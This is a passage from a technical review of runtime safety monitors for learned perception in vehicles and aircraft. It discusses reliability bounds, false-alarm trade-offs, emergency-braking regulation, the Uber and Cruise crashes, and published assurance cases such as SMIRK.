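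Engineers who need only a modest claim can measure the overlap in failures instead of assuming it is negligible. They collect scenes that the perception network got wrong and count how many the monitor misses. The conformal method in the braking example does this with 99 calibration scenes, all of them perception errors. If the monitor tends to fail on the same scenes as the network, the method has to set a lower threshold to keep the miss rate below 5%, which causes more false alarms.

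### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. The idea came from the protection system of the British nuclear plant Sizewell B, which has two channels that can each shut down the reactor. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much software was free of faults, so assessors required it to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary channel is hard-wired and so simple that it might contain no design faults.

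Let p_A be the probability that channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that channel B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A · p_B.

The system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby cautiously assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does, so the system's failure probability is at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B contains a fault does not change from one demand to the next. A's failure may be a sign that the demand is hard, but, given p_B, the probability that B has a fault, it does not make a fault in B more likely. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied. If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and p_B is 1%, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

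The product rule cannot be applied to two imperfect channels, because a hard demand makes both more likely to fail. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues also limit the rule to cases where one channel is simple enough that it might be perfect.

In practice, assessors do not know p_A and p_B exactly, and their doubts about the two may be connected. If they see A fail in a test, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would also affect B. Littlewood and Rushby cover such common causes with a further probability C, at which they assume that the whole system fails. The bound becomes approximately

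C + P_A · P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a plausible and cautious value for C. With that value, the example gives one failure in 50,000 demands, and no improvement to either channel can bring the bound below one in 100,000.

### Perfection without a definition of perception

This theorem can help with a perception monitor even though nobody can state what perfect perception is, because Littlewood and Rushby define perfection by the critical failures of the whole system. The channel does not have to meet a detailed specification. For a car, the guard is perfect if it prevents every collision it is there to prevent, and engineers can use this definition without saying which images contain pedestrians.

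The specification problem returns when developers have to show that p_B, the probability that the monitor is imperfect, is small. Littlewood and Rushby list the evidence that could support this: a formal specification that very probably captures the critical properties, a proof that the software satisfies it, and tests without failures. A learned monitor usually has no such specification, so there is nothing to prove its software against. It also fails some tests, and a single failure caused by its design rules out perfection. For a monitor known to miss 5% of errors, p_B is 1, so the bound on the system's failure probability is p_A, the failure probability of perception alone. The monitor may still prevent most accidents, but the bound does not reflect this.

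The lidar algorithm that Bansal and colleagues analysed is a better candidate. Its detection step has a proof and a specification in centimetres and metres. It has known gaps, including haze and low planks, so it is not a perfect guard against all collisions. Engineers would have to claim perfection only within stated conditions and treat other situations separately.

Suppose 2% of dangerous situations fall outside the guard's conditions. The main system fails in 10% of those and in 0.8% of the rest, which is just under 1% overall. If engineers allow a 5% chance that the guard is imperfect within its conditions, the bound is

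0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.008 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0024,

or 0.24%. Even if the guard were certain to be perfect within its conditions, 0.2% would remain. The situations outside them dominate the result, and they will often be ones that the main system finds hard too.

A monitor and the system it checks can also fail together through a common cause. In the braking example, the controller and the lidar guard use the same brakes and both assume a deceleration of 6 m/s². On the wet road, the car needs 50 m to stop, but the controller brakes at 40 m and the guard at 38.2 m, so both brake too late even if all their measurements are correct.

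Two learned components can also share a misunderstanding of the task. If the annotators never marked people in wheelchairs as pedestrians, a detector and a monitor trained on their labels may both ignore wheelchair users, and comparing their outputs will not reveal the error. Littlewood and Rushby count faults in the understanding of requirements among the common causes. Since the labels take the place of the requirements, it is hard to justify a small value of C for such a pair. A guard that brakes for anything solid avoids this fault because it does not use the labels.

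### When training the controller weakens its monitor

Even a careful measurement of the overlap can become outdated when the learned system is retrained. To estimate how often dangerous situations go unresolved, developers might multiply the rate at which the learned system creates them by one minus the monitor's coverage, which is the share it resolves. After retraining, they would like to update only the rate and keep the old coverage figure. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested whether this is safe.

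The researchers trained a neural network to drive a simulated car directly from its sensor data, and saved it at five stages of training. The monitor used lidar and conventional software to brake before a collision, and was the same for all five versions. Each version drove 2,400 trips without the monitor, among varying numbers of cars and pedestrians. The researchers then replayed the trips with the monitor, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash, so that an earlier false alarm could not change the trip and hide the crash.

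The table shows the results with twice the usual number of other vehicles.

| Training stage | Crashes per km without monitor | Share the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the network's crash rate without the monitor fell by 26%, but its crash rate with the monitor rose by 18%. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, so the monitor could prevent a smaller share of those that remained. Averaged over all four traffic levels, the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per km. Developers who had kept the old coverage figure would have predicted 0.107, 39% too low.

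Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect exists, and do not claim that it is common. They trained only one sequence of networks, and their car was far from ready for the road, crashing every few kilometres even with the monitor. The monitor always made the car safer than the same network alone, although the set-up ruled out accidents caused by unnecessary braking. Such braking could matter, since at the last stage, in the traffic shown in the table, the monitor raised false alarms in 0.8% of time steps, or nearly five a minute at ten steps per second.

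They conclude that developers have to assess the network and the monitor together whenever the network changes. This gets harder as the network improves, because it makes fewer mistakes on which to measure the monitor's coverage.

A possibly perfect guard avoids much of this work. Retraining the main system does not put a fault into the guard's design, so p_B stays the same. Engineers only have to estimate p_A again and check that the new version does not take the car outside the guard's conditions more often. For example, a network that learns to drive faster may exceed the speed at which the lidar guard can still stop the car in time.

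## Is there a fallback that is safe enough to assure and mild enough to use?

The lidar guard brakes for every solid object in the car's path, including a drifting plastic bag. Engineers can accept this only if braking for a plastic bag does little harm. The same applies to monitors that check the perception network. Developers can always catch more errors by making a monitor more sensitive, and at the extreme it raises an alarm on everything. How sensitive they can make it depends on what the system does after an alarm.

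### What a false alarm costs

Most monitors calculate a score for each estimate and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. A stricter threshold gives fewer misses but more false alarms. Better sensors or a better score can reduce both, but changing the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

Let p be the probability, judging by the score, that an estimate is dangerously wrong. Letting it pass causes an average harm of p · C_miss, where C_miss is the harm from a miss. Rejecting it causes an average harm of (1 − p) · C_false, if a justified alarm is harmless. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm when

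p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a false alarm does a ten-thousandth of the harm of a miss, the monitor should reject any estimate with more than about a 0.01% chance of being dangerously wrong. If it does a hundredth of the harm, the limit rises to about 1%. The monitor should then accept an estimate with a 0.5% chance of causing a collision, because the fallback would do more harm on average.

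Dangerous errors are also rare, so most alarms are false. Suppose a car approaches a million obstacles and perception is dangerously wrong about 100 of them. A monitor catches 95 of these errors and wrongly rejects 1% of the other estimates, causing about 10,000 unnecessary stops. The monitor reduces collisions from 100 to five, plus any that the stops cause. If more than about 1% of the stops lead to an equally bad collision, the car is safer without the monitor.

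Research on monitors often uses much looser settings, commonly a threshold that passes 95% of correct answers. At ten frames per second, a car that judged each frame separately would then raise 1,800 false alarms per hour. For the car to stop unnecessarily only once in 1,000 hours, its monitor could wrongly reject just one frame in 36 million. Requiring several suspicious frames in a row would help, but in the braking example the monitor has only three frames to act.

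### Choosing a threshold for unknown dangers

To set a threshold, engineers need examples of the errors the monitor should catch. The conformal method in the braking example used 99 of them. But monitors are partly meant to catch dangers that nobody anticipated, for which there are no examples. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how much this matters. They point out that most studies report averages over all thresholds, such as the AUC. A high AUC suggests that a good threshold exists, but engineers may still be unable to find it.

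They tested four monitors with the three image collections and two network designs that Guérin and colleagues had used, which gave 24 combinations. Each combination faced nine threats, one at a time, again made up of new classes, altered images and adversarial images. An alarm counted as correct if the network's answer was wrong. The researchers chose each threshold using one of four tuning sets and then tested it on other images:

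- familiar images only,
- familiar images and the threat used in the test,
- familiar images and the eight other threats,
- familiar images and all nine threats.

For each tuning set, they tried every possible threshold and kept the one that did best on a chosen measure. They began with F1, a widely used score that combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are justified. In 116 of 864 runs, this produced a monitor that rejected every image, because indiscriminate alarms score well on F1 when most of the tuning examples are errors. If 90% are errors, a monitor that always raises an alarm catches all of them, 90% of its alarms are justified, and its F1 is 0.95 out of 1.

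To fix this, Dang and colleagues then tried balancing the tuning set before using F1, and separately tried replacing F1 with the g-mean. The g-mean is the square root of the product of the share of errors caught and the share of correct answers passed, so it is zero for a monitor that rejects everything. Balanced F1 generally led to more cautious monitors, and the g-mean to fewer false alarms.

Tuning on familiar images and the threat used in the test produced the best thresholds. Dang and colleagues consider this unrealistic for safety-critical systems, because developers who knew the threat would normally add examples of it to the network's training data. Monitors did worse when tuned without knowledge of the threat, so the researchers question whether earlier evaluations represent real use.

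Adding the eight other threats did not make up for the missing one. When the threat was unknown, it was better to use only familiar images and choose the threshold with the g-mean. In the one case Dang and colleagues examined closely, they found that the other threats were too varied. Some images were heavily altered but the network still got them right, while others had barely visible changes that made it fail, so the scores for right and wrong answers spread out and overlapped. Even adding the relevant threat to the other eight made no measurable difference, because its examples were a small part of the mixture.

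These results come from small images, and the statistical tests compare rankings, so they show which method tends to do better but not by how much. The results support the critics on one point, which is that setting a good threshold requires knowing the dangers, and engineers often add monitors because they don't know them.

Neither F1 nor the g-mean takes account of the fallback. Choosing a threshold by either metric would give an aircraft and a car the same one if their monitors produced the same scores, although a false alarm may have far worse consequences for one of them. Engineers who know the consequences of their fallback can instead decide how many false alarms the system can tolerate, set the threshold on ordinary recordings to match, and accept whatever protection this gives. They still won't know what share of unknown dangers the monitor misses, but a milder fallback allows a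 stricter threshold.

### Aircraft and cars

A landing aircraft usually has a mild fallback. If the camera system's estimate of the runway looks doubtful, the aircraft can break off the landing, climb away and try again. Pilots train for these go-arounds and airports plan for them. A false alarm uses extra fuel and takes some minutes, and if one approach in ten ends in a go-around, an aircraft needs about 1.1 approaches per landing on average.

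Going around also does not depend on the suspect perception, because the aircraft can climb away using satellite navigation, its altimeter and its attitude sensors. Engineers can therefore assure this fallback, like the geofence, with conventional methods.

But going around only postpones the problem. If low sun or fog caused the alarm, it will probably cause another on the next approach, so the aircraft needs a different landing aid or a different airport before its fuel runs low. Soon after touchdown, too little runway remains to take off again. Even shutting down a nuclear reactor can be complex and require expert operators, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite Fukushima as an example. The reactors there shut down after the 2011 earthquake, but their fuel kept producing heat, and the tsunami knocked out the power needed to cool it.

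A car on a motorway cannot simply leave the situation. Suppose it is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s² for an obstacle that is not there. Another car is following one second behind at the same speed, and its driver needs 1.5 seconds to react. By the time the driver brakes, the gap has shrunk from 20 m to 13 m and the following car is 9 m/s faster. If it brakes equally hard, it hits the car in front about 1.5 seconds later at a relative speed of roughly 32 km/h.

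Pulling over is gentler, but the car must then locate the hard shoulder and check that no other vehicle is in the way. If the alarm means that perception is unreliable, this fallback relies on the component that has just failed. A car that stops in a city street can also harm people without hitting them. Bloomfield and Rushby note that San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis obstructed emergency responders.

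This difference explains part of the disagreement about monitors. When an aircraft can go around, engineers can accept frequent false alarms and use a simple, cautious monitor. On a motorway, the monitor has to be right nearly every time it intervenes, so it must perceive the scene almost as well as the system it checks.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the most common last layer on today's roads. It brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, it is standard on almost all new light vehicles.

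NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127 in May 2024 and made minor changes that November (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The standard applies to passenger cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes). National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* summarises the main requirements. A vehicle must be able to avoid any contact with a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at speeds up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians.

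The rule also limits false braking with two track tests, described in *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* by 4activeSystems, a maker of test equipment. In one, the car drives over a steel trench plate, the kind used to cover roadworks. In the other, it passes between two vehicles that are not in its path. In both tests, the system must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to the driver's own braking. Braking below that limit is much less dangerous for the driver behind. In the motorway example, 1.5 seconds of it would shorten the gap by less than 3 m.

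Two tests cannot show how often a car brakes without cause, however. A system could pass both and still brake hard for no reason once every 100,000 km. If 100 million cars each drove 20,000 km a year, that would happen 20 million times annually. The agency's original rule, as published on the government's govinfo site, discusses two alternatives to the tests, documentation of the developer's process and a requirement to store data. Stored data from real driving might have given a better estimate of the rate.

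### A specification without a definition of a pedestrian

FMVSS 127 defines its terms by reference to test equipment (eCFR) and never specifies which images contain a pedestrian. A "lead vehicle" is a vehicle test device travelling ahead in the same lane, and a "pedestrian test mannequin" is a device that meets specifications in another regulation. The car passes if it does not touch them, whether it uses radar, cameras or a neural network.

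This is good evidence for the defenders. A regulator wrote a precise requirement for a guard without first having to solve the specification problem, and a tester can check whether a guard meets it with a track, a mannequin and a stopwatch.

The critics can reply that the specification covers only the tests. Whether a car that stops for the mannequin will also stop for a person in a wheelchair or a child behind an umbrella again depends on perception, and many carmakers use learned image recognition to detect pedestrians. Engineers still need evidence about all the scenes the standard leaves out. That evidence can come from crash statistics, which are available for AEB because millions of cars already have it.

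The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, compared crash records of cars with and without automatic emergency braking (AEB). Collision warning combined with automatic braking cut police-reported front-to-rear crashes by about half. Pedestrian detection reduced pedestrian crashes by about 27%, with no clear benefit on unlit roads at night. Tests by the American Automobile Association, which Bloomfield and Rushby cite, found AEB somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against side collisions at junctions. Those systems met an older and weaker voluntary standard.

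Automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents many crashes, but its miss rate is far too high for an assured guard. The people driving cars with AEB are also attentive most of the time. Jha and colleagues warn that last-second protections, which work well for human drivers, may be less effective against the unpredictable failures of autonomous systems. We therefore cannot tell from statistics on human drivers how well AEB would protect a car that drives itself.

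### Why the rule is not yet in force

NHTSA's automatic emergency braking requirements were due to apply to most manufacturers from 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the date to 1 September 2031, with an extra year for small manufacturers (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The proposal is still open for comment. Preliminary tests on 2025 models indicated that current systems struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. NHTSA also asked for data on false braking and on the dangers of unexpected braking.

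False alarms are harder to avoid at high speed because stopping distance grows faster with speed than the distance needed to swerve. At 10 m/s, a car braking at 6 m/s² needs 8 m to stop, and a driver who swerves 2 m sideways at 5 m/s² needs about 9 m to get past a stationary obstacle. By the time the guard has to brake, the driver can no longer steer around the obstacle, so braking is almost always necessary. At 100 km/h, the car needs 64 m to stop but only about 25 m to swerve. Between those distances, the guard must already be braking, while an attentive driver may be about to change lanes. To avoid every collision by braking alone, the guard has to intervene in situations that most drivers would resolve themselves.

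Carmakers made a similar complaint about the rule. John Bozzella, president of their trade association, said that it would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" and make vehicles more expensive. The association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February. The agency forecast in 2024 that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. A safety group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) calls the delay unnecessary and finds it confusing that the government is speeding up the introduction of autonomous vehicles, which also use automatic braking.

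False braking is already a problem on some trucks. According to Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in a magazine for truckers, the regulator opened an investigation in May 2023 after 18 complaints that certain Freightliner trucks had braked without an obstacle, in some cases to a complete stop in their lane. Truckers have also blamed false braking on shadows under bridges and on guardrails in curves. The rate can't be estimated from 18 complaints, because nobody knows how many drivers did not complain, but they show that a simple last layer can create the hazard in the motorway example.

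### The Uber crash

The constantly changing classifications were only one of the failures in the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona. The car was about 50 m from the woman when the lidar software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. At roughly 19 m/s, it could have stopped in 31 m.

According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, the software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second because it was concerned about false alarms. During that second, the software was supposed to check whether the danger was real, or the human operator was supposed to take over. The operator was looking at her phone. After that second, the software still did not brake fully, because Uber had restricted hard braking to cases where it could prevent the collision. Full braking from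 the moment the software recognised the danger would have halved the impact speed, to about 10 m/s.

The delay supports the relocation thesis. Uber's engineers did not trust their perception system enough to brake whenever it raised an alarm, so they reduced false alarms by having the car ignore the alarm for a second and relying on a human operator as the fallback. They never showed that this fallback would work, so the uncertainty moved from perception to the operator's attention.

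But the crash also supports the defenders. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with that system active. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. A guard with separate software, built for ordinary customers, would probably have saved her life even though Uber had not solved the classification problem. The simulations come from the manufacturer, and because they cover only this crash, they do not show how often the same guard would have braked unnecessarily during Uber's test drives.

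### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7 mph.

According to the technical review that Cruise commissioned, the car made this second movement because it classified the collision as a side impact and did not recognise that someone was underneath. It was programmed to clear the lane after a minor side impact. That is sensible after a scrape with another car, because a vehicle standing in traffic is a hazard, but it was wrong with a person under the car. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks later. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the company's poor initial handling of the incident helped make the reaction so severe.

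The Cruise crash gives the critics a stronger case than Uber's. The car correctly raised an alarm after detecting the collision, and the failure lay entirely in the choice of fallback. The car could stay put or pull over, and choosing between them required an accurate picture of what had just happened, so the missing specification had moved from the monitor to the fallback.

Cruise recalled all 950 of its vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after a collision like this one. This fix did not require anyone to define a pedestrian under a car or collect training examples of one. But a stopped car may block a lane, which does little harm on a city street at night and a great deal on a motorway. A company that wants the milder response for minor scrapes has to show that its cars can tell a scrape from hitting a person.

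## What published safety cases for monitors prove, measure and assume

A company needs an assurance case to show that its cars can tell a scrape from a collision with a person, but few complete cases are public. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published what they believe is the first complete and open one for a learned component of a driver-assistance system, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*.

SMIRK is an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and runs only in a driving simulator. A radar measures the distance and speed of objects ahead. If a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If the network detects one, an out-of-distribution detector compares that part of the image with the training data, and a few simple rules reject implausible detections, such as pedestrians in mid-air. The car brakes only if the detection passes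 every check.

In the braking example, an alarm makes the car brake, but in SMIRK an alarm prevents braking and leaves control to the driver. SMIRK's monitor checks only the pedestrians the network reports, so it can prevent unnecessary braking but cannot catch a pedestrian the network missed. If the monitor raises a false alarm, SMIRK does not brake for a real pedestrian.

### From the braking requirement to the monitor

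Borg and colleagues chose the easiest conditions they could so that they could finish the whole safety case. SMIRK is designed for speeds up to 70 km/h in clear daylight, on rural roads that are empty except for at most one upright pedestrian. The argument follows AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring learned components, which requires 34 documents.

SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues split this in two. For the "if", the network must identify pedestrians whenever the radar indicates a collision less than four seconds away. For the "only if", the component must "reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data".

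This second requirement moves the specification problem to the monitor. The original requirement forbids braking for anything that is not a pedestrian, while the new one requires the monitor to reject whatever looks unfamiliar. The two agree only if everything the network mistakes for a pedestrian looks unfamiliar and every real pedestrian looks familiar. Reviewers from the project's partner organisations formally inspected and approved the requirements, but nobody proved that the two agree.

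The table shows what supports each of the main claims.

| Claim | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The hazards are missed pedestrians and unnecessary braking | Workshop of the partner organisations | Judgement |
| The driver can brake if SMIRK does not | Same workshop | Judgement |
| Rejecting unfamiliar input prevents unnecessary braking | Formal inspection, tests with simple shapes | Judgement and measurement |
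| The images cover the design conditions | Code reviews, automatic checks of the data | Judgement and measurement |
| The network and monitor meet their numerical targets | Tests on 208,884 images | Measurement |
| The whole system brakes when it should | 38 simulated scenarios, repeated with small random changes | Measurement |

None of the claims has a mathematical proof. Borg and colleagues relied on testing because they considered formal methods too immature for a network of this size. They took the numerical targets largely from earlier work, including an example in the AMLAS guidance, rather than deriving them from an acceptable accident rate.

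### The threshold and the results

The monitor is an autoencoder that reduces each image to 1,024 numbers and raises an alarm if the mean squared difference between the image and its reconstruction exceeds 0.004. Borg and colleagues chose this threshold so that the monitor would reject about as many validation images as there were outliers among them. All these outliers were cylinders.

At first the autoencoder received the whole camera image. This worked well for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but the background obscured the difference between a pedestrian and a cone. The final version receives only the part of the image in which the network found a pedestrian, stretched to the proportions of an average pedestrian. It does not run for objects closer than 10 m, where it could not reliably tell cylinders from people.

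Engineers who had not developed the network then tested it on simulated people and shapes that were not in the training data.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-image sequences with more than one miss, within 80 m | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

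The monitor rejected every cube and pyramid, and without it the system would have failed the first target. But the monitor also removed 2,762 correct detections along with 307 false ones, or about nine correct detections for each false one. The number of missed pedestrians within 50 m rose almost eighteenfold. The system met the third target only because the test used a looser limit than the written requirement.

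Nearly all the rejected pedestrians were the same simulated construction worker. According to the paper's detailed results, the monitor rejected 2,546 correct detections of him, 203 of a boy and 13 of a businesswoman. A rough calculation from these figures shows that the system missed the worker in 8 to 9% of his images within 50 m, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues reported a separate check for the boy, which he passed, but not for the worker. The network recognised the worker, but the monitor probably discarded the result because he looked unfamiliar, as the training images showed only three adults in casual or business clothes.

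Once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK also treats it as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter, since each scenario contains only one object. A single rejected image can therefore stop the car from braking for that pedestrian at all. The five-image target tolerates one missed image, which makes sense only if the next image can correct the mistake.

None of this appeared in the simulated drives. SMIRK braked for the pedestrian at the first opportunity in all 25 basic scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 to 20 m ahead of the car. SMIRK never braked for a shape, but there were only 13 scenarios with shapes, plus 13 variations. Even if these were a random sample of the objects on real roads, the 3/n rule would exclude only rates of unnecessary braking above about 12%. The shapes also all had the same simplified radar signature, and Borg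 and colleagues acknowledge that a more realistic one might have changed the results.

They also found that a simulator is a poor source of non-pedestrian examples, because it contains only what someone has scripted. They leave open how to specify which of these examples the data must contain. This supports the critics, because a monitor meant to reject everything except pedestrians needs a description of everything it must reject.

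### From missed cars to crashes

SMIRK's targets concern images, and its safety case does not estimate how many accidents a 3.2% miss rate would cause. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, try to calculate the link between misses and accidents for a camera-based object detector.

Salvi and colleagues' monitor learns the conditions in which the detector misses objects. Its input describes each image by weather, type of road, time of day, brightness, contrast and blur. From about 6,100 labelled street photographs, the algorithm formed ten groups of similar conditions, each with a typical example and a rule that predicts whether the detector will be reliable. An engineer can read these rules and dispute them. The logic is fuzzy, so an image can belong partly to a group. The detector was unreliable in two groups, one of dark city streets on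 clear nights and one of city streets under an overcast sky. Salvi and colleagues excluded these conditions from the ODD.

They then wrote an assurance case for one situation, a stopped car ahead. It multiplies three numbers:

- The detector misses an object in 23% of frames, after an allowance for sampling error.
- A stopped car is present in 0.22% of frames. This assumes one stopped car every 500 m, a speed of 40 km/h and ten frames per second.
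- Every miss leads to a crash.

The product is 0.051% per frame, or about 18 crashes per hour at ten frames per second. The true rate must be far lower, because one missed frame does not cause a crash. In the system the case describes, the car loses track of an object after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a collision. If misses were independent, the probability of 14 in a row would be about one in a billion. But consecutive frames are almost identical, so a detector that misses a car once will probably miss it again. Salvi and colleagues avoid estimating this correlation by assuming the worst, which is safe but makes the bound too loose to be useful. They leave the acceptable crash rate to the user and ask a safety expert to review the result.

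The monitor affects this calculation only through the two excluded groups, not through its performance during operation. Salvi and colleagues measured that performance separately on new photographs from within the ODD. In about 40% of them, the detector missed something and the monitor raised no alarm. The monitor caught the error in only 1.75%. For hazardous misses, the results table shows no safety gain, although Salvi and colleagues say in the abstract that their monitor increased safety more than its competitors did. A neural network caught most of the hazardous misses but raised unnecessary alarms on 77% of the images. Salvi and colleagues say their monitor's gain was low because the ODD already excludes the difficult conditions. However, the misses without an alarm in about 40% of the photographs suggest that many difficult images remained.

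### Which detectors can count towards a safety target

If a safety case has a numerical target, engineers need to know how much credit to give each monitor. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) work this out for a system that recognises stop signs on German roads in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*. The chance that the system misses a sign and gives no warning must be below 0.2%, with 99.99% statistical confidence.

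Engineers can show this by testing the network on 100,000 images of stop signs and finding that it misses fewer than 149, assuming the car never leaves Germany and the test data are perfect. Kläs and colleagues then add complications one at a time and calculate the failure rate allowed in the tests.

| Added to the calculation | Failure rate allowed in tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20% |
| The system is outside its intended conditions in 0.05% of cases | 0.15% |
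| A monitor detects at least 30% of the missed signs | 0.21% |
| A location check detects 49.5% of the cases outside the intended conditions | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.15% |

The second row is pessimistic because Kläs and colleagues assume that the network always fails outside its intended conditions. They see no alternative, since infinitely many situations fall outside those conditions and nobody can test them representatively.

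They treat the next two rows differently from each other. Engineers can measure the 30% because the test images contain signs the network missed. In the example, the monitor caught 85 of about 200 missed signs, and 30% is the cautious lower limit. This figure holds only if later errors resemble those in the test, the same condition that limits conformal guarantees.

The fourth row concerns situations outside the intended conditions, which Kläs and colleagues call "out of scope". Advanced detectors for these situations learn only from in-scope examples. Engineers can measure how often a detector wrongly rejects in-scope examples, and they can compare detectors on collections of unusual images. But no representative sample of out-of-scope images exists, so Kläs and colleagues see no reasonable way to justify an absolute detection rate. They recommend using such detectors as a last line of defence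 and consider it questionable to count them in a numerical argument.

In the example, half of the out-of-scope cases occur because the car has left Germany. A location check using satellite positioning detects 99% of these, or 49.5% of all out-of-scope cases (0.5 × 0.99). The calculation treats the other half, such as cases with a new design of stop sign, as undetected.

SMIRK rejected every cube and pyramid in the tests, but by this argument that does not show how often it would reject a deer or a hay bale. The tests could show only how often it rejects pedestrians within the design conditions, and that rate was discouraging.

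The location check still depends on judgement. Kläs and colleagues say that the 0.05% usually cannot come from statistics alone, so engineers combine data from vehicles in use with cautious expert estimates. The number matters because if the car were out of scope in more than about 0.4% of cases, half of them undetected, even a network that never failed on German roads would miss the target. Engineers can estimate how often cars cross a border far more easily than how often they meet an unfamiliar scene, which partly supports the defenders, but the critics are right about the other half of the out-of-scope cases.

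### What regulators and standards ask for

EASA's guidance asks developers to monitor a learned system's inputs, outputs and internal representation. Valentin and colleagues explain that developers can monitor the inputs by checking that the aircraft is inside the ODD. They can monitor the outputs by estimating the network's uncertainty, comparing several networks, or checking whether the estimated runway corners form a plausible runway. How to monitor the internal representation is still an open problem.

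The guidance covers what EASA calls Level 1 and 2 applications, which assist a human or work alongside one. Valentin and colleagues say that it specifies what developers should monitor, but that developers must still show how many errors their monitor catches. They also point out that DO-178C, the established standard for aviation software, does not accept testing as sufficient evidence, because testing cannot show that errors are absent.

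The most relevant standard for road vehicles is ISO 21448, published in 2022, which Borg and colleagues followed in draft form. It deals with hazards that arise although nothing is broken, such as a camera network failing to detect a person. Developers identify the conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, test the known scenarios and search for unknown ones. They then estimate how likely the car is to meet a dangerous scenario they have not found, and accept the remaining risk if it is small enough.

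That last estimate has the problem Kläs and colleagues describe, since nobody has a representative sample of unknown scenarios. Borg and colleagues note that standards like this set high-level requirements and leave each organisation to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. The SMIRK project chose its own monitor, threshold and 7% limit. The American braking rule, by contrast, prescribes exact tests.

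ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on the safety of AI in road vehicles, in 2024, and was still preparing it when both groups wrote. Kläs and colleagues mention that its drafters were already considering assurance cases for safety-critical learned components. A developer who builds such a case has to make the same kind of argument as Borg and colleagues.

### Assumptions that go unstated

An assurance case can expose a weak assumption only if someone writes that assumption down. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, examined how well researchers do this. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers, dated 2014 to 2024, on control, verification and runtime assurance for systems such as robots and vehicles. They sorted the assumptions by subject, such as physical dynamics, sensing, learned perception or the starting state.

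Most of the assumptions in the surveyed papers concern the model of the system. The papers often left assumptions about sensing and perception underspecified, and rarely stated assumptions about neural networks explicitly. Safety was the most common guarantee, but it often held only for certain starting states, as with the taxiing monitor, whose guarantee requires the aircraft to start on the centre line.

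A perception monitor therefore depends most on the assumptions that are least documented. However, the survey covers only research papers chosen because they contain clear guarantees, and it does not show how carefully companies document their products. The researchers also classified the assumptions by judgement.

SMIRK is better documented than most, but it illustrates the pattern. Its network must identify pedestrians "when the radar tracking component returns" a collision time below four seconds, so if the radar misses a person, the network has not violated its requirement. The requirement implicitly assumes that the radar detects everyone, and the simulated radar gave little reason to question this. The workshop explicitly assumed that the driver can brake, and therefore rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable, but the project did not test whether drivers who rely on such a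 system still brake in time.

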